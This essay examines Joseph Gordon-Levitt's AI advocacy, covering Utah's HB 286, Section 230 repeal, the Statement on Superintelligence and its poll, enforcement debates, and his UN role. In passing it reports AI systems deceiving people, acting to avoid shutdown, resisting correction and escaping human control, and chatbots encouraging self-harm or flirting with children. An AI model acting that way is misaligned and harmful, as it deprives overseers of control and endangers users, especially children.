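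Utah's House speaker, Mike Schultz, told Deseret News that the bill went well beyond protecting children, and Cullimore objected that it regulated a general technology rather than particular products. They backed another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm. Chris Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute in Utah, argued that regulators leave television to parents and should treat AI the same way. In a survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, 80% of voters held parents primarily responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, but 87% also wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. Gordon-Levitt took much the same position in December 2025, writing that parents should do all they can but asking whether they could really carry all of the responsibility.

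Fiefia has since defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and could reintroduce the bill in 2027. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has asked Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, according to *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026).

The memo was part of a wider federal effort to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration found onerous. The law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out that the order's wording suggested an exemption for child safety, which makes the attack on HB 286 harder to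 explain. However, a president cannot repeal a state's law, and the privacy group EPIC has argued this against each federal move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Only Congress can clearly override the states, and by December 2026 it had not done so. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would bar state AI laws for three years. A letter against the draft was signed by 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia. A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers, but would spare rules that protect minors. Utah could then require HB 286's child protection plans but not most of that bill's other provisions. Lori Trahan,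 one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand, and Democrats take control of the House in January. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states were meanwhile passing more narrowly targeted AI laws by June, including some on how chatbots deal with children.

### Section 230

Gordon-Levitt's most disputed position concerns Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law (Durbin's office, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). Gordon-Levitt spoke for the bill in Washington in February 2026, alongside parents whose children had been harmed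 online. According to the text he published in *Senators are people too*, he said that companies might have prevented some of that harm if they had known people could sue them, and that he wanted the bill to pass "100 to 0".

The fullest case against him is Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026). He had said that Section 230 made sense for early websites, which he described as neutral, like telephone companies, but not for today's platforms. Techdirt is right that this gets the history wrong. Congress passed the law in response to a court ruling against Prodigy, an online service that removed offensive posts to keep its forums family-friendly. The judge held that because Prodigy moderated, it was liable for defamatory posts it left up, so a service was safest if it removed nothing. Section 230 let services moderate without taking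 on that liability.

The practical objection to repealing Section 230 is the legal cost. Techdirt estimated that a company can use Section 230 to get a baseless lawsuit dismissed for $100,000 to $200,000, but that winning the same case on free speech grounds would cost $5 million or more. Meta and Google can afford that, but a small site can't, so it would delete whatever anyone threatened to sue over. A coalition of human rights groups, parents and young people also urged him to reconsider, warning in Fight for the Future's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt: Listen to Queer Youth on Section 230* that repeal would endanger young people, activists and journalists.

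Gordon-Levitt answered his critics within a week in *Explaining My Section 230 Speech*. He said he wanted to reform Section 230 and agreed that, without it, legal bills could have put HitRecord out of business. He saw the repeal date as a way to force technology companies to negotiate. He favours a reform from an article by Jaron Lanier, Allison Stanger and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. They distinguish free speech, which is what a person says, from commercial amplification, which is a platform's use of software to promote posts for profit. Gordon-Levitt would keep the protection for speech and let the government regulate amplification.

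The distinction is a reasonable starting point for a new law, but the Durbin-Graham bill doesn't contain it. If the two years passed without an agreement, every service would lose its protection, and small ones would suffer most. The threat is therefore a poor way to pressure Meta, which, according to Techdirt, has itself run ads calling for changes to Section 230.

Later verdicts have also undercut his claim that people cannot sue the platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that a New Mexico jury found that Meta misled users about the safety of its platforms, and that a California jury found that Meta and Google negligently designed theirs to be addictive to young people. Those cases concerned the companies' own statements and designs rather than users' posts. Repealing Section 230 would probably do even less about AI chatbots, because the law covers material that someone else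 provides, whereas a chatbot's operator helps to create every reply. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

The repeal bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Sunset Section 230 Act*. Unless Congress passes it, it will lapse in January, when Durbin retires. Durbin has a better chance of passing a narrower bill, which would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators had put this bill into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. The narrower bill is closer to what Gordon-Levitt says he wants than the repeal he endorsed. In March, after that endorsement, he published a conversation about Section 230 with Cody Venzke of the American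 Civil Liberties Union, which has opposed changes to the law.

### The high road and the low road

Gordon-Levitt supports all of these bills for much the same reason he gave in Lisbon for wanting government to set the rules. At the Fortune conference, he said that a company that takes the "high road" may lose to a competitor on the low road. Suppose two companies sell AI companions, and each could hold children's attention for longer by dropping a safeguard. A company that drops it gains customers if its rival keeps it, and avoids losing customers if its rival drops it too, so each earns more by dropping it in either case. A large enough fine for dropping the safeguard would make keeping it more profitable for both.

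The argument depends on safety losing customers, which isn't always true. Parents may prefer a product they trust, and lawsuits can make carelessness expensive even without new legislation. Companies also sometimes accept a commercial disadvantage voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This counts against Gordon-Levitt's claim that big businesses are "not set up to prioritize anything but profits".

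It weakens his argument about competition much less. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. One company can evidently hold back to its own disadvantage, but doing so alone gains the public very little time.

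Gordon-Levitt also asked the Fortune audience why AI companies should "not have to follow any laws". Taken literally, the premise is false. The companies were already subject to consumer protection, negligence and copyright law, and a federal law limits the data they can collect from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, about how they protected children who used companion chatbots. Adam's parents were suing OpenAI. But California's two new laws, SB 53 and SB 243, were not yet in force when he spoke, as they took effect in January 2026. Most of the older laws also can be used only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. He would have been right to say that few laws told AI companies what to do before anyone was harmed, which is what he had wanted from SB 1047.

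Stephen Messer, a technology entrepreneur in the audience, told Gordon-Levitt that his arguments were falling apart in a "room full of AI people". Messer said that privacy concerns had decimated the American facial recognition industry and let China take the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt answered that opponents of regulation often pick out bad laws to argue against all laws, and that the United States needed "a good middle ground". His answer was fair but rather general, and he could have cited the bills themselves. A company with $500 million in revenue can publish a safety plan without falling behind China, and the United States gains no advantage from letting chatbots flirt with children. Messer's objection is much stronger against rules that would slow down training. In that case Gordon-Levitt's own argument about the low road works against him, because an American law would not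 bind Chinese companies.

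## The call to prohibit superintelligence and his demands since

Two months before his exchange with Messer, Gordon-Levitt signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which demands far more than a slowdown in training. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published it on 22 October 2025. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement names no authority to impose the prohibition and sets no threshold for scientific agreement or public support.

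Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of today's AI, signed the statement, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the singer Kate Bush. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed too. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The statement leaves enforcement open, which is probably why people who disagree about so much else could all sign it.

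*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories on the morning of the launch, and the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 by the end of October. In mid-2026 the institute showed 134,015 signatures in its list of open letters but 71,390 on the statement's own page, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The smaller number is probably out of date, because it is so close to the October total.

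### The poll

The institute released a poll with the statement to show that the public agreed. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and said many researchers thought such AI could follow human-level systems within months or even weeks. After reading it, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This figure combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with about 34% who would wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable.

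The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that only 5% of respondents wanted companies to develop superintelligence as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes undecided respondents and the roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business processes, so 64% is the fairer figure.

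The poll is good evidence that Americans want caution but weaker evidence that they want a prohibition. Respondents could support several approaches to advanced AI at once, and 64% supported an immediate pause while 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Regulating AI like software, which seems much less strict, was at least as popular as the pause. Many people evidently supported conflicting policies.

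Opposition was 72% among people who scored well on a quiz about AI and 49% among those who scored badly. However, respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid a shutdown, so their scores partly reflected how dangerous they already thought AI was.

### Whether it is a ban, and whether it could work

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the launch announcement, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In Russell's view, it only asks companies to take proper precautions with a technology that they themselves say could well wipe out humanity. Gordon-Levitt similarly presented it to his readers as a call for basic safety standards.

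This reading fits the first condition. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and that requirement isn't usually called a ban on medicine. The reading doesn't fit the second condition, because superintelligence would remain illegal if the public didn't want it, even if every scientist considered it safe. Tegmark says in the same announcement that experts want to "ban it". As Nolan noted, researchers also disagree about whether current methods can produce superintelligence, so a consensus on its safety may be very distant, and the prohibition would be a ban in practice if there were no realistic way to lift it.

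Some critics doubt that a government can ban superintelligence before it exists, and Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". Taken literally, this is wrong, since Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, before anyone had managed it. But cloning is a recognisable procedure, whereas a developer cannot know before training whether a model will outperform all humans at nearly everything, and will already have broken the law if later tests show that it does.

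Tegmark answered this in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* carried the debate. According to the summary in *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?*, Tegmark would write the law around harms, so that it wouldn't need to define superintelligence. A company would have to demonstrate that its system will not teach terrorists to make biological weapons, cannot overthrow the government and will not escape human control. American drug regulators similarly require clinical trials instead of listing every possible side effect in advance. The comparison is weakest on control, because a drug trial exposes a limited number of patients to a limited danger, while fully testing whether people can control a superintelligence may require building one. Tegmark's standard would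 work better on earlier models, because each would have to pass before a company trained a stronger one.

Ball's own objection is about enforcement. Zvi recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball called the statement counterproductive and argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". A government would need to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and what they are training, and have the power to stop them. Other governments would have to do the same, or development would move abroad. An international body that could inspect every large data centre would hold a great deal of power, which should worry anyone who, like Gordon-Levitt, fears concentrated power. The signatories could reply that a public goal has to come before a treaty, and that countries have negotiated inspections of nuclear sites. But inspectors would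 find it harder to tell training runs from ordinary computing than to tell uranium enrichment from ordinary industry.

The AI Futures Project has since proposed a compromise. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, because it doesn't believe anyone can prevent the technology permanently. It is easier to verify that a date has passed than that scientists agree, but a delay doesn't guarantee that superintelligence will be safe when it arrives, and it would need nearly as much enforcement as a prohibition.

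### Why he signed

Gordon-Levitt announced in a video on X that he had signed the statement. He said that he too wanted AI to help cure diseases and strengthen national security, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, but he asked why companies couldn't build a separate tool for each purpose instead of "one big product that does everything". He said the reason was money, and accused the companies of wanting a product that imitates a person, poses as a friend or lover, seduces children, blurs truth and falsehood, and helps authoritarians. He restated the statement's two conditions as "we can prove it's safe" and "the public actually wants it". His first condition is stricter than the statement's, since scientists can agree that something is safe without proving it.

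Money is certainly part of the answer, because a company with one general model can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Generality also has technical advantages. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much a separate tool can do for medicine, but finding a cure also means reading papers, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A system that could do all of this would be useful for much else, including weapons research. A separate tool isn't necessarily safe either, particularly one for national security. Other signatories, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, share Gordon-Levitt's preference for controllable tools, but they argue more from the danger of losing control than from the companies' motives.

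His definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. He said the companies used the word to mean imitation friends and lovers. Such products do not need anything like superintelligence, as Meta's chatbots had already shown. The statement would also prohibit a superintelligence that ran laboratories and never flattered anyone, though most of his complaints would not apply to it. Most of his reasons therefore support the prohibition less well than they support rules on manipulative chatbots, which he was already campaigning for. His worry about authoritarianism supports the prohibition better, because whoever controlled a system that outperformed everyone at nearly everything would have extraordinary power, even if the system always obeyed.

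In their 2024 TIME essay, he and Ruffalo cited warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The message he attached to his signature in 2025 doesn't mention extinction, although the statement he signed lists it as a concern. He may have thought voters would more easily recognise a danger they had already encountered on their phones.

### The "Hiroshima moment"

A few weeks after signing, he made two claims at Web Summit that seem to undercut the statement. He said that models contain no intelligence except that of the people behind their data. He also rejected a comparison that he said Silicon Valley often makes between AI and the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In his account, the comparison implies that the first country to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work)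 could push a button and win. He said that models were improving "bit by bit" and that there would be no "Hiroshima moment".

If models couldn't exceed the people they learned from, superintelligence would be impossible and he would have had no reason to sign a call to prohibit it, so he probably means something narrower. Lavin reported that he was still insisting in September 2026 that AI is not a person, and he uses the point mainly to argue that people deserve the credit for what AI produces. An AI could depend entirely on human work and still outperform every human, because no one person has read more than a tiny fraction of its training data.

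Gradual progress is also compatible with a prohibition, since a model can become dangerous by small steps. It also weakens the objection about rivals, because if nobody wins by arriving first, a country that stops short of superintelligence loses less when another continues. But without a sudden jump, inspectors would have no obvious point at which to declare a model superintelligent, and lawmakers could reasonably prefer to tighten the rules as models improved. He told the same audience that society could "accelerate and go fast" while also steering. These views are consistent with supporting the prohibition as a precaution, but they are better reasons for the step-by-step regulation he wants elsewhere.

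They also depend on how gradual progress is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Public models had since reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

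A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 21% a month and tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, models would manage tasks of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. Software tasks are only one part of intellectual work, so the trend doesn't show when superintelligence would arrive. Gordon-Levitt was right that progress comes in steps, since a 21% monthly gain involves no single leap, but he was wrong if he meant that governments have plenty of time. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, and at METR's rate the tasks that models can manage become ten times as long in that time. A developer a year behind would have models that managed tasks only a tenth as long. That gap gives the argument about racing China more force than he allowed, though it wouldn't amount to a Hiroshima moment.

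### The United Nations post

Gordon-Levitt had spoken in the UN's General Assembly Hall by January 2026. That month, he published an essay in *Joe's Journal* praising the UN. He wrote that anything so ambitious would be imperfect, but that people should root for it anyway. The UN then made him its first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance. The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026) dates the appointment to 17 March, although his two-year term formally began in February.

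The post is unpaid and gives him no power over policy. According to IGF's *UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance*, he explains digital policy to the public, attends events and promotes the Internet Governance Forum, a UN body where governments, companies and campaigners discuss the internet as equals. The forum is an odd place for someone who wants governments to impose rules on companies, but it gives him access to officials from countries where an American actor would otherwise have little influence.

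In July he sent a video message of under three minutes, *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* (Gordon-Levitt, 2026), to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. He asked for policies that were effective, enforceable and fair. Hardly anyone would object to these aims, but the UN would find it hard to make policies enforceable because it depends on its member states to enforce almost anything.

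He was much blunter in September, at TIME's dinner for the people it had named the most influential in AI, who included him. He said of AI companies that the law "should be shutting them down" because of how they operate, Dodds reported. This goes beyond the Statement on Superintelligence, which would let the companies keep selling their existing products. He objects to their conduct, however, so a company could presumably stay open by changing it. Courts seldom close a large business for the kinds of wrongdoing he alleges. They more often order it to pay or to stop a particular practice, and Anthropic kept operating after its settlement with authors.

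That month the companies' own leaders were also warning about AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", warned of concentrated power and called for incident reporting (Pearl, 2026, *Altman and Amodei Performed Their Stop-Us-From-Murdering-the-World Routine*). In a New York Times video in October, however, Gordon-Levitt said that "we shouldn't be scared of an AI" but should be concerned about the people building it (Ray, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*). When the newspaper asked what worried him most, he objected to reducing the subject to one frightening soundbite. He then named the decline of democracy and of human empathy, and said that companies were betting on taking over the entire economy, which he called totalitarianism.

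The Times also asked Gordon-Levitt why anyone should listen to an actor. "Don't listen to an actor", he answered. He recommended Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Bengio, and people who work on AI safety and policy. He said he had read them, so anyone who didn't want to could use him as "a shortcut".

Gordon-Levitt is right that a famous person can bring specialists' work to people who would never read it, but the shortcut leaves out much of what these specialists argue. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives a reason to be scared of AI itself. His central concern is that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would resist correction, which could be disastrous even if its builders meant well. Russell and Gordon-Levitt are closest on social media. *Human Compatible* describes how software that maximises clicks can learn to make people easier to predict, and Gordon-Levitt made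 a similar point in the October video when he said that companies were training models "to hijack your intimacy".

### The demand in Congress and at the UN

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Signing the statement doesn't commit Gordon-Levitt to the bill, which contains many details the statement left out.

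Those details make the bill easier to attack. The list of precursor traits addresses the problem that nobody can recognise superintelligence before building it, but a list broad enough to give early warning may also cover models already on sale, as Reason's headline alleges. Ball predicted roughly this outcome when somebody turned the statement into a policy. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers might find this easier to define, but they would still have to decide how much human involvement was enough, because AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies.

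UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for less than a prohibition. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had asked for a similar framework in September, when he told the General Assembly that the danger was "technology without accountability", a view close to Gordon-Levitt's. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Trump told the same session his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. A framework without the United States would not bind the American companies that Gordon-Levitt most wants to restrain.
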